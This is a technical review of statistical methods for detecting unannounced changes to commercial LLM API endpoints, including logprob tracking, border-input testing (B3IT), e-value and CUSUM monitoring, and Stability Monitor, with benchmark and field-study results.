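Its lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily and the averages depend on which changes the benchmark includes. Some of the largest changes, such as removing all of a model's weights, would be obvious to anyone because the model no longer works. If every altered version were either perfectly detectable or completely undetectable, an average of 0.915 would mean that about one in six was undetectable.

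The methods differ more clearly on small changes. Chauvin and colleagues counted detection as good when the ROC AUC reached 0.9. By that standard, Model Equality Testing could detect pruning only once half of the weights were removed. The algebra questions could detect it when a sixteenth were removed, and logprob tracking when 1/1,024 or less were removed. Chauvin and colleagues also found that logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

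A ROC AUC of 0.9 is still not enough for an hourly alarm. If the scores of unchanged and changed pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level would catch only about 30% of the changes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An hourly monitor with that rate would raise about 88 false alarms per endpoint each year. (A lasting change is easier to catch than these figures suggest, because the monitor can keep collecting replies and compare larger samples.)

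In their later paper on single output tokens, Chauvin and colleagues extended TinyChange to smaller changes and to nine models. Logprob tracking again detected fine-tuning very well. Model Equality Testing did much worse, and the algebra questions did worse still, although they had done better than Model Equality Testing in the first paper's overall average. The retest supports the main result, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same kinds of change.

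TinyChange has no quantized models, new system prompts or server changes, all of which matter in practice, so it doesn't directly test the method on faults like the ones at xAI and Anthropic in 2025. The GPT-4o update is the 2025 case closest to its fine-tuned versions, but that update involved far more training than 512 conversations. Adding random noise to the weights roughly imitates quantization, since both shift many weights slightly, but the rounding errors from quantization are not random noise.

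The models were also small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (weights) in the first paper and up to 9 billion in the second. The method's sensitivity on the leading commercial models, which are probably far larger, can only be inferred from these results. The simulated traffic reproduced the effect of sharing a server with other customers, but a commercial provider may also send successive requests to different types of chip. An unchanged endpoint's logprobs would then vary more than they did in the experiment, making small changes harder to detect.

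### Why LoRA changes are harder to detect

All three methods had trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's large weight matrices. LoRA keeps those matrices fixed during training, trains two much thinner ones for each, and adds their product to the original. This leaves far fewer numbers to train but restricts the update to a few independent directions. The number of directions is called the rank, and TinyChange used a rank of 8.

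Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of their smallest model, using the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

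LoRA needed 256 steps to change the model's weights about as much as one ordinary step. Smaller changes in the weights usually produce smaller changes in the probabilities, so the tests unsurprisingly missed more of the LoRA changes.

The paper explains the gap through the rank. Any update matrix *A* has a set of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much it does in each independent direction. The size of *A* is the square root of the sum of their squares. The best approximation of rank *k* keeps only the first *k* directions, so its size is

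‖*A*ₖ‖ = √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

which can't exceed the size of *A*. With singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the full update has size √14, or about 3.7, and its best approximation of rank 1 has size 3. If LoRA finds something close to the best approximation, its updates will be smaller than ordinary ones.

That explains the direction of the difference, but not a factor of 3,000. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the eight largest contribute at least 8/1,000 of the sum of squares, so the best approximation of rank 8 is at most about 11 times smaller than the full update. TinyChange also applied LoRA to only some of the model's layers, which widens the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the training settings. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each step, although LoRA users normally choose a higher one. In the usual LoRA setup, one of the two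 thin matrices also starts at zero, so their product hardly changes in the first few steps, which would fit the way the ratio shrank as training continued. A provider's real LoRA update may therefore be easier to detect than the benchmark suggests.

### Tracking 189 commercial endpoints

Each request cost so little that Chauvin and colleagues could run the method on commercial services. They sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers over more than four months in 2025, though they did not track every endpoint for the whole period.

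Every hour, the software calculated *S* between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them. It also kept a running mean and standard deviation of *S* over the last 100 values, or about four days. It reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and above 1.0. This rule was much stricter than raising an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 5%. With 189 endpoints each tested 24 times a day, a 5% threshold would have produced more than 200 false alarms daily even if nothing changed.

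Each condition matters for a different kind of endpoint. On a stable endpoint, *S* might average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Twelve standard deviations above the mean would be only 0.29, so without the second condition the rule would report quite small shifts. On an erratic endpoint with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the first condition would require *S* to reach 1.5.

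The 1.0 minimum is high. A difference of 1 in a logprob multiplies or divides the probability by *e*, about 2.7, and the differences have to average more than 1 over all the listed tokens. An update that made every listed token either 1.5 times more likely or 1.5 times less likely would give an *S* of about 0.41, so it would not count as a change even on a perfectly steady endpoint. The June change in the worked example would not count either. Short changes are also harder to catch. A six-hour change would fill only a quarter of a 24-hour window, so it would have to shift the logprobs by about 4 on average. The benchmark results, which include detecting changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, therefore don't show how sensitive the field study was.

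Even so, the rule flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Total tracking time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
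| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Some endpoints changed repeatedly. One DeepSeek model accounted for three of the nine alarms at Fireworks, and the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 set off three at Nebius between August and October. Two of the 37 alarms were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the study may have counted two events twice.

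Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect these to be the most stable, since anyone can download the weights and keep them. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) served a closed model, open-weight endpoints accounted for about three quarters of the tracking time and had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, against 0.3 for closed models. That difference is still large, but it may come from how companies host the models, because a host can change its software, its chips or the precision at which it runs a model even when the weights are published.

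The absence of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have produced about six alarms, and the chance of none would have been about 0.25% if changes were independent. But seeing none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year, and the study can't rule out any number of changes too small for the rule to detect. Model identifiers may also matter, since one of OpenAI's unchanged endpoints served a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, while an Azure endpoint listed simply as GPT-4o changed once.

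Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the changes as identified "with high confidence", whereas the paper calls them suspected. Both descriptions are defensible. A jump of 12 standard deviations is very unlikely to be ordinary noise, so the outputs probably did shift. But the size of the jump doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because consecutive values of *S* share most of their data and four days of history can't show how an endpoint varies from week to week. For example, an endpoint that moved to different servers every other weekend could look newly changed each time.

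Chauvin and colleagues could not measure the errors in the count because they had no record of when each provider really changed something, and none of the providers they asked confirmed any changes. Some of the 37 may be false alarms. The number of changes that the rule missed is unknown and could be much larger, because the rule required such a big shift.

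## Detecting changes from output text alone

Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs, and most don't. When Chauvin and colleagues queried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 710 responded and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs. None of the 189 endpoints in their field study was run by Anthropic or Google.

Their later method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), also requests one token at a time but needs only the token itself. With most prompts, that token would reveal very little, because a small update rarely changes which token the endpoint returns at temperature zero.

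For some prompts, two or more next tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most probable. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. If "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.45, for example, rounding determines which one is returned, so repeated requests return a mixture of the two. If an update makes "Yes" slightly more probable, the endpoint will answer "Yes" every time. A monitor that saw both answers in March and only one in June has good evidence of a change.

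### What happens as the temperature falls

The advantage of border inputs comes from a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how far a small change in the model moves the probabilities of its answers, and the noise is the random variation in the answers drawn. With only two candidate tokens, the calculation is short. Let *g* be the first token's lead, meaning its score minus the other's. Its probability is

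*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*))

If an update shifts the lead by a small amount δ, *p* moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ/*T*. A single draw has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) δ² / *T*²

The paper's formula for a full vocabulary has the same structure. Lowering the temperature magnifies any shift in the scores, which is why *T*² is in the denominator. But if one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly as exp(−*g*/*T*), which is much faster than *T*². In a tie, *p* stays at 0.5 at every temperature, so nothing offsets the magnification. These are the values of SNR² for δ = 1:

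| Temperature | Exact tie | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

As *T* approaches zero, the ratio goes to zero if one token has the highest score and to infinity if two or more tie for it. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. The ratio does not go to infinity if a change moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, but they show that almost no direction of change does this.

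Another of their theorems converts the ratio into error rates. For the best possible test of *n* replies, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of missing a small change approaches

P(*Z* ≤ 1.645 − √*n* × SNR)

where *Z* follows the standard bell curve. Suppose an update shifts the lead by 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a tied prompt, a monitor would need about 62,000 replies at temperature 1, 620 at 0.1 and only six or so at 0.01. With a prompt whose favourite leads by 1, it would need about 3.4 million replies at a temperature of 0.1.

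### Why ties occur

Exact ties between scores occur only because computers store them with limited precision. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, in which consecutive values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two candidates whose scores differ by less than that can easily round to the same value. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports an exact tie for first place at 1.5% of 18,689 positions in a model's output.

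A tie alone doesn't make the answers vary at temperature zero, since the software could break it the same way every time. The answers vary because commercial servers are also nondeterministic. Their rounding varies between requests and can move one of the tied scores up or down a step.

*Vega-Fafnir* compared several ways of running the same model. At the 296 places where their texts first diverged, the top two tokens were exactly tied 39% of the time, and nearly always within 0.25 of each other. In a similar comparison, *FACT* (2026) found different tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions, and about 92% of those 128 were exact ties. Both papers found that the top two tokens are very close where the answers diverge. With 32-bit arithmetic, *FACT* found no disagreements at 52,224 positions.

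So border inputs arise partly from low-precision arithmetic. If a provider served its models deterministically, B3IT would find no border inputs at temperature zero. Rounding also limits the method's sensitivity. If scores move in steps of 0.125, a change much smaller than one step can leave many ties intact, even though sensitivity at an exact tie is unlimited according to the theorem.

### Finding border inputs and checking them later

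B3IT has an initialization stage, which the monitor runs once, and a detection stage, which it repeats:

1. The monitor assembles thousands of very short prompts, mostly single tokens. For a model with an unknown tokenizer, such as Claude, it starts with strings that many other tokenizers treat as one token.
2. It sends each prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and requests one token of output.
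3. It keeps the prompts that produced more than one answer, and stops once it has enough. The main experiments used five.
4. It sends each of these prompts another 50 times and stores the answers as the reference sample.
5. At each later check, it sends each prompt three more times and compares the new answers with the reference.

Trying each prompt three times is only slightly better than trying it twice. Let *f* be the share of prompts that are evenly split border inputs. Two tries reveal half of them and take an average of 4/*f* requests per border input found. Three tries reveal three quarters and take an average of 4/*f* − 2/3, if the monitor stops as soon as two answers differ. When 1% of prompts are border inputs, two tries take 400 requests per border input found, three take 399.3, and four take about 456.

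In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6%. A monitor has to repeat the search for every endpoint because border inputs rarely carry over. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, the odds that it was also one on another endpoint serving the same model were 2.4 times higher than for other prompts. Between different models, the odds were only 1.07 times higher.

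*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* criticizes B3IT for using border inputs chosen separately for each endpoint, and adds that the monitor may need new ones after each change. The paper's own tool, Stability Monitor, uses the same prompts for every endpoint, but it makes 800 requests per fingerprint, while a B3IT check makes 15. Repeating B3IT's initial search is cheap, since it cost an average of $0.0045 per endpoint in the B3IT field study. The stronger objection is that endpoint-specific prompts are poorly suited to comparing providers.

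B3IT uses only output text and doesn't need the model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes another text-only test, but it compares the endpoint with a local copy of the genuine model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

### Why one prompt is not enough

The simplest detection rule raises an alarm if the new answers include a token missing from the reference sample or lack a token found in it. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the rule's error rates can be calculated as for fair coin tosses.

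The 50 reference replies almost certainly include both "Yes" and "Sure". If nothing has changed, three new replies are all "Yes" or all "Sure" with probability 2 × (1/2)³, so the rule raises a false alarm 25% of the time. With ten new replies, this falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If *k* tokens are tied, the probability that *n* new replies miss at least one is at most *k*(1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ, so ten replies to a three-way tie can produce false alarms up to about 5% of the time.

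Missed changes are much rarer if the changed model always returns one of the two tied tokens. The rule then misses the change only if all 50 reference replies were that same token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰. Chauvin and colleagues also prove that no rule could do much better. With ten replies on each side, this rule's two error rates add up to at most 0.5%, and no rule can bring that sum below 0.05%.

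Applying the rule to five prompts, with three new replies each, would give a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of at least one false alarm. For their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples. If the reference is 25 "Yes" and 25 "Sure", three replies that split two to one between those tokens have a distance of 0.17, three that all match one of them have a distance of 0.5, and three of a new token have a distance of 1.

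On an unchanged endpoint, the average over five such prompts reaches 0.5 only if all five give unanimous replies, which happens once in 1,024 checks. If a change breaks all five ties, the average always reaches 0.5. A monitor could instead raise the alarm when at least four of the five prompts give unanimous replies. This would also catch changes that break only four of the ties, but it would increase the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

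Fifteen replies to a single prompt would produce even fewer false alarms, about 0.006%. But using several prompts is less likely to miss a change, because a small update might not break the tie on a given prompt. In the experiments, five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times.

These calculations assume even splits and independent replies, but real border inputs can be lopsided. If the split is 90 to 10, three replies agree 73% of the time even when nothing has changed. The search reduces this problem somewhat because it finds such a prompt only 27% of the time in three tries. Independence is harder to ensure. Three requests sent during a quiet hour might all join similar batches and get the same answer, even though the endpoint would give mixed answers at a busier time.

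The distance is also a poor measure of the size of a change. A small update can be enough to break the ties, so a larger one may not increase the distance much further unless it produces new answers. A different model could do so and push the distance towards 1.

### Results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on the extended TinyChange benchmark. With five prompts and three new replies per prompt, it achieved a ROC AUC of 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, the next-best text-only method, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

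B3IT was nearly as accurate as logprob tracking, with a ROC AUC of 0.87 even when detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It isn't much more expensive, since the $2.20 covers all 15 replies every hour, compared with about $1.42 for logprob tracking with ten.

OLMo 2, one of the nine models, began its answer to every prompt with the same token, so the researchers generated two tokens and used the second. A commercial model that always opens with the same word would presumably need the same adjustment. The benchmark's limits also apply to B3IT, and a ROC AUC of 0.9 is again too low for single hourly checks to produce reliable alarms.

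### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Some of these served reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

| Search | Endpoints with at least one border input | Endpoints with at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, without reasoning endpoints | 95 (73%) | 86 (66%) |
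| 2,000 prompts, without reasoning endpoints | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000 prompts, with reasoning endpoints | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

All the percentages are out of 131. The last column matters more for monitoring because the tested version of B3IT uses five border inputs. Doubling the number of prompts helped only a little, so a longer search probably wouldn't find enough border inputs for most of the remaining endpoints. In the conference abstract, Chauvin and colleagues say that border inputs are easy to find, but they limit this claim to non-reasoning endpoints. Some reasoning endpoints could not be sampled cheaply.

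In a separate search for the field study, with up to 5,000 prompts per endpoint at temperature zero, the number of border inputs found depended heavily on the host. The search found 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API and none for the same model on Amazon's service. It found 59 for OpenAI's GPT-4o after only 440 prompts, but none for Google's Gemini 3 Flash on either of Google's two services. B3IT therefore extends monitoring to some, but not all, of the closed models that logprob tracking had not covered.

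In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, 62% had at least one border input at temperature zero, and about 80% did at temperatures slightly above it. As the temperature fell towards zero, the results approached a limit that differed from the results at exactly zero. Chauvin calls this a mystery and suspects that hard-coded behaviour at zero is only part of the explanation.

Exact ties might explain much of it. At any temperature above zero, the software picks at random between two tied tokens. At exactly zero, it may simply take whichever comes first in its list, so the answer varies only if rounding breaks the tie. If so, ties that go unnoticed at temperature zero would show up at the slightly higher setting.

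### Eight changes in 23 days

For the field study, Chauvin and colleagues selected 93 endpoints on OpenRouter, excluding free endpoints, those charging more than $30 per million tokens for input and output combined, and those that added many tokens to a one-letter prompt. They found five border inputs on 54 of the 93. (The appendix lists only 53 such endpoints, which makes almost no difference to the rates below.) They sent each border input three times a day for 23 days. Even hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

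A change counted as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. Eight endpoints had such a change, and one of these changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog. Random draws are very unlikely to explain the others. If an unchanged endpoint reaches 0.5 once in 1,024 checks, four such days in a row would be almost impossible. A lasting shift in traffic or hardware could still have broken the ties without any change to the weights.

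The rule could also miss real changes. If a border input's reference answers were split 60 to 40 and an update made the model always give the more common answer, the distance would be only 0.4.

Fifty-four endpoints over 23 days amount to 3.4 endpoint-years, so eight changes imply a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the rate found with logprobs:

| | Logprob tracking | B3IT |
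|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189 | 54 |
| Total tracking time (years) | 42.8 | 3.4 |
| Changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint per year | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| 95% interval, if changes are independent | 0.6 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 4.6 |
| Frequency of queries | Hourly | Daily |
| Condition for an alarm | Average logprob shift above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the mean | Average distance crosses 0.5, with at least four days on each side |

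Chance could explain part of the gap, since the intervals overlap slightly. Two of the eight changes affected the same DeepSeek model at different hosts and may have had a common cause, which would make the B3IT rate less certain than its interval indicates.

The alarm rules also differ in which changes they report. The logprob rule reported only large shifts. A much smaller shift can break a tie, so B3IT would probably report more changes even on identical endpoints. But B3IT's four-day condition ruled out short-lived changes and any change near the beginning or end of the study. Only about 15 of the 23 days could have produced an alarm, and counting only those days would raise the rate to about 3.6.

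The two methods also had different requirements for endpoints. Logprob tracking needed providers that return logprobs, while B3IT needed endpoints whose answers vary at temperature zero. A host that spreads requests over a changing mix of machines might have more border inputs and also change its setup more often, in which case B3IT would have selected the less stable endpoints. The logprob study also ran during 2025, while the B3IT study included late January 2026. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run both methods on the same endpoints at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4o would be a good candidate because it has returned logprobs and has many border inputs.

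## Monitoring an endpoint continuously

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for comparing an endpoint on two dates. If it ran every hour, it would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed (8,760 tests × 0.05). If the tests were independent, there would be a 71% chance of at least one false alarm on the first day.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0006%. With ten replies on each side, the permutation test can't produce a p-value below about 0.001%, so it would never raise an alarm. The correction also requires the monitor to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

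Pooling more replies before each test doesn't help either. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a scientist who recalculates a p-value after every few subjects and stops once it falls below 5%. With most common tests, the scientist is certain to get a false positive eventually, and so is a monitor that keeps adding replies and retesting.

### Accumulating evidence with e-values

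An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the endpoint has not changed, and we can think of the e-value as the payout on a $1 bet that it has. If the endpoint has not changed, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1. A large payout is therefore evidence of a change.

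A gambler who reinvests every payout has, after *t* bets,

*M*ₜ = *E*₁ × *E*₂ × … × *E*ₜ

Suppose each bet is fair given the results of all the earlier ones. Ville's inequality then says that, on an unchanged endpoint,

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α

With a threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

A monitor that already calculates p-values can convert them. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is any number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 1/2, this is 1/(2√*p*). Suppose an endpoint changes between the fourth and fifth checks:

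| Check | p-value | e-value | Accumulated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 10 | 97.7 |

A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a p-value fell below 5% would have raised a false alarm at the second check and detected the real change at the fifth. The accumulated evidence first passes 20 one check later, at the sixth.

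The product also detects a change more slowly after a long period without one. On an unchanged endpoint, three quarters of these e-values are below 1, and the product typically shrinks by about 18% per check. After 100 such checks, it would be around 4 billionths. If the endpoint then changed and every check gave an e-value of 5, the monitor would need 14 checks to reach 20, compared with two if the change had come at the start.

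### CUSUM charts and simple thresholds

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which dates from the 1950s, solves this by forgiving past losses. In its multiplied form, the rule is

*C*ₜ = *E*ₜ × max(*C*ₜ₋₁, 1)

Whenever the evidence falls below 1, the next bet starts again from 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (*E-detectors*, 2022) cite a classical result that if the distributions before and after the change are both known, and each *E*ₜ is the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the new observation is after the change than before it), no procedure with the same false-alarm performance has a shorter worst-case average delay.

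Forgiving losses weakens the guarantee, because a CUSUM chart that runs long enough will usually raise a false alarm. Statisticians therefore judge the chart by its average run length, the average number of checks before the first false alarm. A threshold of *b* ensures an average run length of at least *b*. An hourly monitor that should average no more than one false alarm a year would therefore use a threshold of 8,760 rather than 20.

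An average can hide early false alarms. A rule that raised an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waited two years would also average a year. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that charts built from valid e-values prevent this, because with a threshold of *b*, their chance of a false alarm within the first *t* checks is at most *t*/*b*. At a threshold of 8,760, the chance is at most 1.9% in the first week.

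The simpler alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single check gives an extreme result and ignore all earlier checks. The field study of token probabilities used a rule much like this, with its threshold of 12 standard deviations. To compare the two approaches, suppose that each check produces a score *x*, which follows a standard bell curve until a change raises its average. The CUSUM chart uses the e-value exp(*x* − ½), which suits a rise of one standard deviation. Both rules average at most one false alarm a year:

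| Rise in the average score | Average delay with a simple threshold | Average delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 276 hours | about 18 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 22 hours | about 7 hours |
| 3 standard deviations | 4 hours | about 4 hours |
| 5 standard deviations | 1.1 hours | about 2.5 hours |

The simple threshold is slightly faster for large changes but very slow for small ones. Permutation tests also add a delay. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which converts to an e-value of 50, so even a completely different model would need three checks to pass 8,760.

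### How Stability Monitor works

Stability Monitor combines a permutation test with e-values. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes the procedure:

1. The monitor sends a fixed set of prompts to the endpoint, each several times, for a total of 800 short requests. It converts the first token of each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pieces of text close together. These embeddings form the baseline fingerprint, *F*₀.
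2. Every few hours, it takes a new fingerprint, *F*ᵢ, in the same way.
3. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old and new embeddings. It then adds up these distances over all the prompts.
4. A permutation test, which shuffles the old and new replies within each prompt, turns the total into a p-value, *p*ᵢ.
5. It uses e-values to accumulate the evidence from *p*₁ to *p*ᵢ. If the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

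The energy distance is

2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

The energy distance is closely related to the MMD in Model Equality Testing. Suppose an endpoint used to answer "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and now answers "Yes" 80% of the time. If the embeddings of the two words are 1 apart, the average distance is 0.5 between old and new answers, 0.5 among old answers and 0.32 among new answers, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If the two answers were "Yes" and "Yeah", with embeddings only 0.2 apart, the same shift would give 0.036. Prompts whose possible answers differ in meaning therefore contribute most of the total, which makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in wording.

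A typical fingerprint takes under ten minutes, but strict rate limits or a slow endpoint can make it take several hours. The paper gives no price, but at GPT-4.1's launch prices, 800 requests with 20 input tokens and 10 output tokens each would cost about 10 cents, or $210 a year at one fingerprint every four hours. That is affordable for a few important endpoints but about 100 times the estimated cost of hourly checks with B3IT.

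### The problem of a shared baseline

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results. Stability Monitor can break this condition because it compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, *F*₀, until it raises an alarm. Each p-value is valid on its own, but if *F*₀ is unrepresentative, *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and the rest will all tend to be low. A low p-value therefore makes the next one more likely to be low too.

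The effect can be large. Suppose a fingerprint were a single number that followed a bell curve. If the baseline were two standard deviations from the endpoint's true average, 22% of later comparisons would give p-values below 5% even though nothing had changed. If the monitor converted each p-value with 1/(2√*p*) and multiplied the results, the product would grow without limit for about one baseline in six. Those baselines would be certain to cause a false alarm, although the threshold of 20 was supposed to keep the overall risk below 5%.

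According to Ramdas and Wang, e-values can be multiplied if they are independent, or if each has an average of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Neither condition generally holds when the checks share a baseline. Ramdas and Wang also show that the plain average of several e-values is valid however they depend on one another, but this result requires the number of checks to be fixed in advance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* cites their book for its method but doesn't specify how it converts the p-values, how it combines them or what threshold it uses, and it doesn't discuss the shared baseline.

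A monitor could preserve the guarantee by giving each check a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and keeping a running sum of the weighted e-values. This works however the checks depend on one another, but it has very little statistical power. With equal weights on a year's 8,760 hourly checks, an e-value of 5 at every check would bring the total to only 5 by the end of the year.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much the error rate rises in a similar case, where many new data points share one reference set. It combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which multiplies them together. With three times as many new points as reference points, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5% in large samples, and the true rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. These figures are averages over possible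 reference sets. For the worst tenth of sets, the rate is at least 72% at the three-to-one ratio. Stability Monitor compares whole fingerprints instead of single points, so the exact figures don't apply to it.

A larger baseline would fix most of this. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, reuse one set of reference examples throughout. Their proof that the method keeps the promised average run length holds only in the limit, as the reference set grows, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments. In the single-number example above, averaging 30 fingerprints into the baseline would reduce the chance of a misleading baseline to less than one in 1,000. Collecting them would take 24,000 requests and, at one fingerprint every four hours, five days. The baseline would then also include some of the endpoint's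 ordinary variation between busy and quiet hours.

### Results of the controlled tests

To test Stability Monitor, its developers ran open-weight models on a local server, took a few hourly fingerprints, and then changed one thing:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Inference software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
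| Precision | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Immediate detection of 8-bit quantization is a good result, since Model Equality Testing often missed it. But that test used far fewer completions and different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses queries more efficiently.

The temperature change was much smaller. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, it raises the most likely token's probability from 0.77 to 0.82. Detecting it took 18 fingerprints, collected over 18 hours with 14,400 requests. Accumulating evidence probably made this detection possible, but a baseline that was unrepresentative by chance would also produce a small, persistent difference. More fingerprints of the changed endpoint can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the uncertainty is in the baseline.

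Stability Monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. That is weak evidence about long-term monitoring, because each test began with only a few fingerprints of the unchanged model. Even 50 checks without one would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% per check. A local test server also lacks the changing traffic and mixture of machines that cause much of the variation at commercial endpoints.

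### One model at several hosts

Project VAIL, which developed Stability Monitor, publishes its results on the Stability Arena website. The site shows how many times each endpoint has changed and how much each host's version of a model differs from the others. The clearest published example is still Kimi K2 in November 2025, when Stability Monitor raised near-constant alarms for DeepInfra's endpoint and none for Moonshot's.

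A single bad baseline is unlikely to explain all of DeepInfra's alarms, because each alarm replaced the baseline. If Stability Monitor used the formula and threshold from the worked sequence, an alarm at the first comparison with a new baseline would require a p-value of about 0.06% or less, so a long run of such alarms would almost never happen by chance. The answers really did differ from one fingerprint to the next, but the alarms don't show whether DeepInfra was changing its setup or just spreading requests over different machines.

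The developers also compared fingerprints taken from several hosts on 27 and 28 November. Each host's fingerprints were closer to each other than to any other host's. Someone who knew that an endpoint belonged to one of these hosts could therefore have worked out which one. The comparison covers only two days and a selection of hosts, and a host that changed its hardware might no longer match its old fingerprints.

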